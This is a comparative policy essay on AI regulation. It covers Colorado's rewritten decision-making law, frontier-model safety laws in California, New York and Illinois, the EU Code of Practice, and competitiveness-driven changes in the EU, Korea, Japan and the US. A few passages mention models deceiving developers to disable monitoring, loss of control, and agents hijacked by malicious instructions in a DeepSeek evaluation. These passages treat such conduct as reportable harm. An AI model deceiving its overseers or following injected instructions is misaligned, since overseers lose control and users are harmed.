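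Most of the consumer rights in the 2026 law were already in the 2024 law, and legislators mainly removed the duties around them. They improved the right to human review by defining it. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and must not "default to the system output". But the new condition attached to the right makes review easier to refuse, because a review can be technically easy and still cost more than a company considers reasonable.

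The trigger is narrower than before but much wider than the federal one. The 2024 law applied when an AI output helped with a decision and could change the result. The 2026 law applies only when the output actually affects the result, for example by ranking or scoring people, and is more than a trivial factor. A score that is one of five considerations could meet this test without being the principal basis for the decision. However, legislators exempted most health-care providers covered by federal privacy law, except in employment decisions, though these providers must still give patients a general notice.

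Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, as under the 2024 law. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. People who think a system discriminated against them can still sue under existing discrimination law. The 2026 law says how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in such cases, and prevents either from using a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Legislators therefore kept liability for discrimination but removed the duty to look for it beforehand.

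The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027, and may also issue rules on what counts as material influence, which could widen or narrow the law considerably.

### Did Colorado's justification change?

Colorado's reasons are harder to code than OMB's. The 2024 law's title includes "consumer protections", while the 2026 title names only the technology and the type of decision. The only findings in the 2026 text concern the content and format of explanations. The last section declares the act necessary for "the immediate preservation of the public peace, health, or safety", but this is a standard Colorado formula that keeps a referendum petition from delaying a law, so it isn't evidence of a safety-based justification for regulating AI.

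The sponsors' statements are more useful. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) says that people denied housing or a job because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes. It adds that the bill does this without being "onerous" for business. On that evidence, the justification is still rights-based, with competitiveness second, but the right at the center of the law has changed from equal treatment to something like a fair hearing.

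Democrats held the legislature and the governorship in both years, and Senator Robert Rodriguez was a lead sponsor of both bills, so a change in party control can't explain the rewrite. The 2024 bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7. The 2026 bill passed 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The wider margins suggest that the removed duties were the contested part.

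### Opposite cuts

OMB kept duties that officials owe to their own agencies but removed most of the safeguards an affected person would notice. Colorado's legislators kept most safeguards of that kind and instead removed the duties that companies carried out internally.

These rewrites fit fairly well with the view that a law's justification shapes its duties. OMB's competitiveness-based rewrite removed notice and opt-out, while Colorado's rights-based one kept notice, explanation and review. They also fit Kaminski's distinction, since OMB moved towards treating harm as a risk to manage across many cases, and Colorado moved towards treating it as something that happens to one person who can object. I would not put much weight on the fit with Kaminski's distinction, because the 2026 Colorado law has almost no statement of purpose. Its idea of harm has to be inferred partly from its duties,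 which makes the match partly circular.

A simpler explanation is that both rewrites were meant to reduce burdens, but the burdens fell in different places. OMB was writing rules for the government's own systems. Testing and impact assessments help an agency avoid buying software that doesn't work, so they are useful even to an administration that wants to move quickly. An opt-out requires the agency to keep staff who can do the job without the software, which reduces the savings. Colorado was regulating private companies, for which a risk program and an impact assessment are recurring costs, while a notice may be little more than a sign or a link. If this is right, the same wish to help adoption can lead to opposite cuts, and a competitiveness-based justification predicts little unless we know who must carry out the duties.

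Both rewrites also removed an explicit duty to prevent or correct discriminatory effects before anyone complains, leaving the subject largely to existing discrimination law. Colorado still appealed to individual rights while OMB appealed to national dominance, so the stated reasons don't explain this change well. Political pressure is a more likely explanation. The Trump administration openly opposes disparate impact as a legal theory, and the duty of care was at the core of a Colorado law that the governor had disliked from the start.

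## Catastrophic-risk laws compared with Europe's code for general-purpose models

OMB and Colorado changed the reasons they gave for regulating the same subject. Rules for frontier models allow a comparison at a single point in time, because several governments regulate the same few companies and give different reasons. California, New York and Illinois aim to prevent catastrophes. The EU aims to keep its internal market working while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

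### The reasons in each text

The three state laws follow a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote in 2026 to match SB 53 more closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), takes effect the same day as New York's law, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

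The stated reasons vary more than the duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has ten findings, nearly all copied from the sixteen in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), including the hope that AI will help with "wildfire forecasting and prevention". New York legislators left out the finding that the act aims to address catastrophic risk. They also left out the one describing whistleblower protections as a key instrument, and the amended RAISE Act has no such protections. New York's findings therefore omit a safeguard that its law doesn't impose, and California's do the same with third-party evaluations, which SB 53 doesn't require.

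The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no findings, so its purpose has to come from its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who spoke in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Illinois nevertheless has the strictest law of the three, since it alone requires a yearly independent audit. The number of findings therefore doesn't determine the duties. The three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk in their operative text, and most of the duties refer to it.

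Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, this is a risk specific to highly capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate these risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure.

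Article 55 gives little detail, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can use its Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply with the article, though signing is voluntary and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused and has to show compliance some other way. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them starting a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

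The Code opens by restating the aims in Article 1 of the AI Act, with the internal market first. A later recital says to interpret every commitment "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". So the chapter has a broad purpose inherited from the AI Act and a narrower one of its own. The coding rule used for other laws would pick the broad one, and anyone predicting the duties from it would expect ordinary product regulation, not tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

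### The shared duties, step by step

All four regimes require a written safety framework. In the three states, a large developer must publish one, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations that follow, and the risks of using a model inside the company. But California's law sets no standards for the content, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less in it.

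Signatories to the Code must commit to more in writing. Their framework must set out criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, divide risks into tiers and describe the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. Because the framework has to be "state-of-the-art", the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can object that it is too weak. A state attorney general can do little more than check that a company's framework covers the ten topics and that the company followed it.

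Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly requires any specific test, whereas the Code sets out a procedure for assessing risk. Before release, the company identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for each, then gathers outside information, evaluates the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. The company continues to run smaller automated tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it has chosen in advance.

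The state laws and the Code differ most clearly on mitigation. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives amateurs real help with a dangerous pathogen. Under the state laws, it must apply whatever mitigations its framework describes and publish a summary of the assessment. It may then release the model unless its framework forbids that. Under the Code, it must keep mitigating and reassessing, and may not go ahead until it judges the risk acceptable. The developer still chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, which narrows the difference, but it has to justify them to the AI Office.

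The state laws require developers to publish more. Large developers must publish their framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing the risk assessments, their results and any role for outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Under the EU code, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it and a report on each model before release (ALLAI, 2025). The public gets summaries, and only where publishing them would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

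Neither justification predicts this contrast. If anything, a text that mentions fundamental rights and democracy should require more public disclosure. A more likely explanation is that the EU has an office with staff to read the documents, whereas the states rely more on journalists, researchers and rival companies.

A state framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights, which are the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. The Code requires signatories to set a security goal and take measures to meet it, including measures against insiders.

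Incident reporting is the last shared duty. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In all three states, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They must also look for incidents in sources such as media reports and research papers, and give users a way to report them.

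### Who is covered, for what, and at what price

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Risks that developers must always consider | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, escape from control | Same | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
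| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same | No fixed number |
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

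CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, which doesn't match the 72 hours in the act as legislators passed it.

Under the revenue test, a company with a 10^26-operation model and $50 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework in any of the three states. It still has to publish a basic report on each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clauses, including the one in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident faces no fine under them. In the EU the same company would have all the systemic-risk duties, perhaps in a simplified form because of its size.

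By contrast, a rich company with a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the state laws but the full set in Europe. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that in May 2026 three models exceeded 10^26 operations and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold would therefore cover about six times as many models. Two of the three models above 10^26 were from xAI and one was from OpenAI, which would leave Anthropic and Google outside SB 53. But Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and developers seldom disclose computing totals, so the count is probably too low.

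Penalties differ even more. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, based on the ceiling reported by the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). California's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

### A rights violation with no deaths

Suppose recruitment companies in Europe and the United States build a screening tool on a frontier model, and the model consistently ranks disabled applicants lower. Thousands of people miss out on jobs they were qualified for. Nobody is physically hurt, and the developer learns of the pattern from a newspaper.

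California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident", defined as unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk. The screening tool fits none of these, so none of the three states requires a report. Even a loss of more than $1 billion in applicants' wages would not qualify, because lost wages are not property damage and biased ranking is not among the model behaviors in the definition.

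In the EU, serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination against disabled job applicants. If the developer had reason to think its model was responsible for such a breach, it would have 15 days under the Code to report it to the AI Office, but the Code does not require the developer to tell the applicants.

Other events change the result, sometimes in surprising ways.

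| Event | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased screening, nobody injured | No report | No report | 15 days |
| Someone steals a model's weights, nobody injured | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A model helps an attacker permanently disable a city's water controls, $300 million in damage, nobody injured | No report | No report | 2 days |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
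| A model deceives its developer to disable monitoring, which increases catastrophic risk, nobody injured | 15 days | 72 hours | No category of its own |

The first row fits the stated reasons, and so does the last, since deception by a model matters mostly to people who worry about losing control of it. The row on stolen weights is much harder to explain. The theft of a dangerous model is an obvious warning sign of catastrophe, yet the three catastrophic-risk laws require a report only after someone has been injured. Europe's code, which puts the internal market first, requires one within five days. It also tells companies to consider near misses when they identify risks, although they don't have to report them.

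### Does the justification explain the scope?

CSIS found that the nine frameworks it compared are similar in how they govern frontier models but differ in what they govern. All nine share four duties, and all but Anthropic's proposal include security measures. They differ on which companies in the supply chain have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count and how much harm makes an event catastrophic. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law.

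The laws and the code appear to agree on method partly because the categories are broad. A law under which a company must describe its risk assessment and a code that prescribes one both count as requiring risk assessment. Incident reporting rules vary just as much, since Michigan's pending bill lets the developer decide whether and how to report. The finding that the laws and the code differ in scope is more reliable, because thresholds and definitions can be compared word for word.

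The stated reasons explain part of that disagreement. The EU's aims include protecting fundamental rights, and breaches of those rights are reportable there. The states aim to prevent catastrophe, and only a few kinds of disaster count. This is weak evidence that a law's justification predicts its safeguards, since a law against catastrophe covers catastrophic harm almost by definition. American legislators also tend to deal with discrimination in separate laws, such as Colorado's, whereas the EU put hiring software and frontier models in the same act. A job applicant may therefore have some protection in both places, under different statutes.

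The Code's protection of fundamental rights also weakened during drafting. Early drafts named infringement of those rights among the systemic risks, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. The final text names only the four risks in the table. A company must still consider risks to rights when it draws up its own list, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them. The AI Act's aims did not change during those months. Similarly, the Council of Europe's negotiators weakened individual rights in their treaty while its purpose stayed the same.

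The main justifications don't explain the computing thresholds either. A legislature worried about catastrophe has good reason to cover more models, especially since Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored dangerous small ones. In SB 53's findings, the legislature instead justifies the narrow scope as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", while conceding that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Competitiveness, a secondary argument in SB 53, therefore predicts the threshold better than the main argument about catastrophic risk. The EU's drafters, not California's, invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act before the evidence of danger is complete.

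The EU rules are also stricter on most points, although their main aim is to make a market work. Going by the main justification, one would have expected the catastrophic-risk laws to be stricter. Legal powers predict strictness better. The Commission can exclude a model from a market of 450 million people, while state legislators have to worry that companies will leave or that the federal government will override them.

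### Did governments copy what companies already did?

If companies already had safety frameworks before any law required them, the duties the laws share are weak evidence about the effect of either justification. Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic could have written existing practice into law and given their own reasons for it.

In the findings of both SB 53 and the New York bill, legislators acknowledge that major developers have "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as a best practice. They argue for a mandate on the ground that not every developer reports consistently or in enough detail. The Code's requirements also look similar to existing practice. In a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, a speaker treats the Code's safety framework as another name for the policies that companies already publish.

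The Seoul commitments, made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, are the clearest common source. Leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks that set limits on severe risks, to assess their models against those limits, and to explain how they would stay within them. Twenty companies have signed, according to CSIS. The commitments came before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and before the EU's experts began drafting the code. Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework, published in July 2025 while legislators were still amending SB 53, recommended that governments at every level impose similar duties, but only on the largest developers.

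Neither text accounts for everything that governments later required. CSIS found that incident reporting, which is common in the laws, was not necessarily part of either text. The Seoul commitments have no whistleblower protections, which California and Illinois both adopted. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Code goes further than companies' existing risk assessments because it makes them consider particular risks, including manipulation, and look at a model's tendencies and access to tools as well as its abilities.

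Companies had often promised more than they did. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another group, SaferAI, scored the best company's risk management at 34 percent. A law that makes companies keep their existing promises can therefore change their behavior even if it contains no new ideas, provided someone enforces it.

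Legislators also left out the most restrictive Seoul commitment, the signatories' pledge to withhold a model if they couldn't keep its risks within their limits. CSIS regards Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in 2026 as consistent with that pledge. An earlier version of RAISE would have made such restraint compulsory, but the final law omits the provision, and neither SB 53 nor SB 315 has an equivalent. The state laws therefore resemble the Seoul commitments most closely in the documents they require. The Code is closer to the pledge because it prohibits proceeding when a risk is unacceptable.

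At least one bill would treat the two systems as interchangeable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is separate from SB 315, would protect some developers from liability for critical harms if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet those conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, which were written to serve the European market.

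The EU's duty to report rights violations came from the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which the Code's experts could not rewrite. Company practice doesn't explain it, because neither the Seoul commitments nor Anthropic's proposal is about discrimination, and a company has little commercial reason to volunteer reports of it to a regulator. The duty is the best evidence in this comparison that a stated concern for rights added something to the rules, though it added only one more kind of harm to an incident report that catastrophic-risk laws also require.

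## What happens to safeguards when competitiveness is the stated aim

If the reasons for a law shape its duties, a concern for competitiveness should remove some duties, just as a concern for rights can add them. We would then expect mostly voluntary rules, with test sites and exemptions for small firms. Since 2025 the EU, South Korea, Japan and the US federal government have all defended AI policies largely as a way to keep up with or stay ahead of rivals.

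These four tests are not independent. The Seoul law professor Sangchul Park describes a worldwide move towards lighter AI regulation from about 2025. Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) lists that move among the pressures that led Korean officials to narrow their rules.

### The EU's simplification law

In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, told EU leaders that heavy digital regulation was holding back European companies. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. The European Parliament approved them on June 16, 2026, on the same internal-market legal basis as the original Act, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on July 27.

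Officials were more open about competitiveness in their announcements than in the law. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) links the amendments to an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers mostly write about late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and promise not to lower the protection of health, safety and rights. They name competitiveness as a goal when discussing companies that must follow two sets of product rules. A coder who ignored press releases would record the aim as simplification, which belongs in the competitiveness family only because it reduces the burden on companies.

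| Subject | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed fields such as hiring and credit | Postponed by 16 months | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as toys and elevators | Postponed by 12 months | August 2, 2028 |
| National test sites for new AI, called sandboxes | Postponed by a year | August 2, 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks from generators already on the market | Postponed by four months | December 2, 2026 |
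| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must support it but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level | July 27, 2026 |
| Public register of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Entries no longer need a summary of the provider's reasons | With the high-risk duties |
| AI in machinery | Duties move from the AI Act to machinery law | By August 2, 2028 |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Two new bans on AI systems | December 2, 2026 |
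| AI Office | New powers to inspect and fine | 2026 |

Lawmakers kept the substance of the high-risk duties, including risk management, human oversight and the fundamental rights impact assessment, and they kept the right to an explanation. Their changes to these duties were mostly delays. But the delay can become permanent for some systems, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

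Under the original timetable, a company that started selling a hiring tool in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the same model, including new copies, indefinitely without complying. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027, though one that updates its software often may lose the exemption, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

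The amendments weaken the duty on staff knowledge, which had applied since February 2025. An unofficial guide to them, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore not quite right to say that they roll back nothing already in force. The loss is small, since the duty was among the vaguest in the Act.

The change to the register could matter more. The summary of reasons would have let journalists and advocates see why a provider had taken its own system out of the high-risk category. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but outsiders will see only a claim that an exception applies. The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration and replace the duty on staff knowledge with encouragement from governments. Parliament and the national governments kept weaker versions of both. Each side of the negotiation made the same competitiveness argument, so that argument can't explain the terms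 of the compromise.

Other amendments fit the prediction closely. Lawmakers created an EU-level sandbox, made a planned monitoring template voluntary and asked for standards that cover several product laws at once. They also extended small-business concessions to firms with up to about 750 employees. For such a firm with €100 million in turnover, the largest fine for breaching a high-risk duty falls from €15 million to €3 million, because the ceiling is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover.

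The bans are harder to explain by the law's stated aim. They cover tools made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, and general tools that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Legislators added the bans during negotiations, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of these images, and justified them by the dignity and safety of the victims. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. A law promoted as simplification therefore contains one of the EU's strictest AI rules, but that rule has its own rights-based justification.

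Lawmakers also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI inside the largest online platforms and for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The office can enter premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. It can fine these companies for breaking any applicable duty, including the impact assessment and the right to an explanation, which the original Act left to national penalties. This improvement covers deployers only when they belong to the same group as the provider, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool from an outside supplier remains under national rules.

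### South Korea's "high-impact" AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act puts human rights first in its purpose clause, but on the day it took effect in January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT said that the Act focuses on promoting industry and follows a principle of "minimum necessary regulation" (Park's translation). Semafor reported that the country wants to become the third AI power after the United States and China.

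Park attributes the binding duties to the politics of the bill. The ministry wanted a law passed quickly and a new field to regulate. Civil society groups wanted rules like the EU's, and the National Human Rights Commission objected to an early draft that told regulators to allow AI first and regulate it later. Legislators deleted that principle and renamed "high-risk" systems "high-impact".

| | EU, high-risk AI | South Korea, high-impact AI |
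|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | The provider must show conformity, sometimes through an outside body | The company reviews whether its system is covered and may ask the ministry to confirm |
| Operating duties | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security | Plans for risk, explanation and user protection, plus human oversight and records |
| Impact on rights | Certain deployers must assess it | Companies must "endeavor to assess" it, with no penalty |
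| Who is told that AI is in use | People subject to the decision | "Users", who are often the companies that bought the system |
| Banned uses | Ten | None |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and more for banned uses | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

Korea's law imposes similar types of duty to the EU's, which supports the relabelling view, but enforces them much more weakly. Only three kinds of breach lead to fines in Korea, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. They include failing to appoint a domestic representative and disobeying a corrective order, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. A company that neglects human oversight would therefore normally be fined only if it ignored a corrective order. A company with $2 billion in turnover could be fined $20,000 in Korea and up to $60 million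 in the EU, 3,000 times as much.

Park reports that the ministry will also investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses, during the grace period for those fines. Legislators had declined to delay the regulatory provisions by three years, so the ministry achieved part of the same result by limiting enforcement.

The ministry's guidelines narrowed the Act further. They largely exclude uses in which a human takes part in the decision, which makes the trigger much narrower than OMB's "principal basis" test for American agencies. The ministry said that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars now qualify. It also decided that companies using AI in their own business are "users", whom the Act protects, rather than operators, which have duties.

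Park illustrates the result with a hiring tool that one company develops, a second resells and a third uses to choose among job applicants. Under the EU's Act, the developer and the hiring company both have duties that protect the applicants. Under the Korean guidelines, the developer and the reseller have duties that mainly protect the hiring company. The applicants are "affected persons", and only the optional impact assessment is clearly meant for them, though the guidelines also recommend considering affected persons. The Korean guidelines keep notice as a safeguard, but the notice goes to the hiring company, which already knows about the software.

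Park has a stake in this debate because he or she chaired the academic subcommittee whose draft became a model for the government's planned amendments. The Act's wording nevertheless confirms the point about users.

Bang (2026), in *Regulatory Governance of AI in the Generative AI Era* (*Laws*), reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The "high-impact" label lowers compliance costs and avoids stigmatizing products, but Bang argues that it leaves the law too unclear to meet a constitutional requirement of clarity. Bang also describes a "liability lightning rod", which shifts responsibility from AI companies to the practitioners who use their systems. For example, a doctor who approves a mistaken diagnosis by software might be blamed for a fault that only the developer could have found.

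Bang credits the EU with more certainty because it lists high-risk sectors directly. The Korean Act also lists its sectors, so its uncertainty probably comes more from the test of "significant impact" and from guidelines that officials can rewrite. Bang also presents the pairing of safety with industrial promotion as distinctive of Korea, but an anonymous reviewer, whose comments the journal published, objected that the EU and China pair them too. If so, the pairing can't explain why Korean fines are so much lower.

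Critics disagree about whether the Korean duties are too burdensome or too weak. In September 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors light regulation, complained of blunt labelling rules, computing thresholds and too much reporting (ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025)). IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* contains the opposite criticism, that promoting industry has left the Act's regulation largely symbolic. Both can be partly right, because a company has to read and prepare for a broad duty even if nobody enforces it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch in South Korea. The ministry has since begun an early review of the Act, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI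 Basic Act changes*.

One set of duties was not narrowed. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for accidents and send the results to the ministry if the system was trained with at least 10^26 operations, is state-of-the-art and could have broad effects on life, safety or rights. Park calls the detailed requirements rigorous and says they survived because they affect few companies. None of those companies was Korean when Park wrote.

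### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Its principles include making Japanese industry more competitive internationally, and they list crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse. The Act creates no testing, notice or impact assessment duties to prevent these harms.

Companies have a duty to cooperate with government AI policy and to try to make active use of AI themselves, but there is no fine for refusing. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. A company that ignores the advice risks bad publicity and strained relations with the ministries it deals with. Existing law on privacy, copyright and crime still applies, with its own penalties. The Act applies mainly to domestic companies and has no reach abroad, according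 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025), whereas the EU and Korean laws both cover foreign companies.

Japan best supports the prediction, since its competitiveness-based law produced almost entirely voluntary safeguards. But Japan's regulatory habits could easily explain this too. Its ministries have long preferred informal guidance to penalties, and they issued voluntary AI guidelines for business in 2024, before the law existed. The government might have written much the same rules if its aim had been safety. Japan has also signed the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI, which would let it keep using voluntary measures for most private companies.

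### Washington's orders and plans

The United States dropped a federal safeguard as it made competitiveness the stated aim of its AI policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to make developers report large training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, in a new order aimed at "global AI dominance", he told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. The reporting duty was already fragile because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in 2024 but never finished it.

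*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends more than 90 actions, mostly for agencies. Many would remove rules or speed up construction. Others address security, such as testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The plan would also require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The day the plan came out, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. So an administration opposed to regulating AI was willing to set conditions on its own grants and purchases.

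In his order of December 11, 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, asked the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order imposed no safety duties on developers. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the states' safeguards remained in force unless a court blocked them or legislators weakened or repealed them.

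In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law. Park lists their six subjects: protecting children, safeguarding communities, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship, enabling innovation and educating Americans. Neither catastrophic risk nor discrimination by automated systems has its own heading. Protecting children comes first, and Trump had already signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. As in the EU, sexual deepfakes led to a binding rule while officials were trying to reduce other duties.

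Security concerns then revived some of the attention to frontier models. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, the administration made a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. In June it issued an export-control directive. A company can decline a voluntary test, whereas willful violations of the main export-control law are crimes. But export controls usually limit who may receive a technology, rather than requiring its developer to test it.

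The Washington Examiner reported that in October 2026 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees advanced AI more as a security problem than as a subject for ordinary regulation. The announcement did not itself impose new safety duties on companies.

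### The renamed institutes

The British and American governments each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and each renamed it in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and they added a team on criminal misuse. The institute continued its work on the risk of losing control of AI, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

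In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept the institute's voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and continued to examine cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks included evaluating foreign models and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

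An evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how the work changed. The center ran an ordinary safety test of whether an attacker could hijack software agents built on the company's models. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those using leading American models. The center also compared the cost and performance of DeepSeek's models with those of American models, and measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives. Neither government gave its institute the power to make a company submit a model, before or after renaming the institute.

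### Strength, type and who pays

The four cases differ in the type and strength of the duties they impose. The table covers only AI-specific duties on private companies, so it leaves out general laws on matters such as credit and discrimination.

| Safeguard | EU | South Korea | Japan | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that AI was used in a decision about them | Binding from December 2027 | Binding, but notice goes to the "user" | Voluntary | None |
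| Human oversight | Binding from December 2027 | Binding for the few systems covered | Voluntary | None |
| Impact assessment | Binding for some deployers from December 2027 | Encouraged | Voluntary | None |
| Risk assessment of frontier models | Binding | Binding above the threshold | Voluntary | Voluntary |

All four governments cite competitiveness, so that aim does not predict which of them require human oversight. The EU and Korea require it because earlier negotiators included it, and neither repealed it when priorities changed. Competitiveness better predicts whether duties become stronger or weaker. In the three places that already had binding duties, later decisions weakened most of them by delaying them, narrowing them, reducing the penalties or removing them. But competitiveness does not predict how strict the rules are overall, since the EU's are still by far the strictest of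 the four after its simplification.

The same political pressure may have produced both the new reason and the weaker duties. The bargaining in Brussels and Seoul suggests that it did, and nothing here rules it out. Some duties went against the trend and survived intact or grew stronger, and these often fall on foreign companies. Korea's frontier rules covered no Korean model. Most of the companies that build both general-purpose models and popular products on them are American, so the AI Office's new powers will affect them most. US export controls exist to keep technology from rivals. A government that wants its own industry to win has a reason to spare domestic companies, but much less reason to spare foreign ones.

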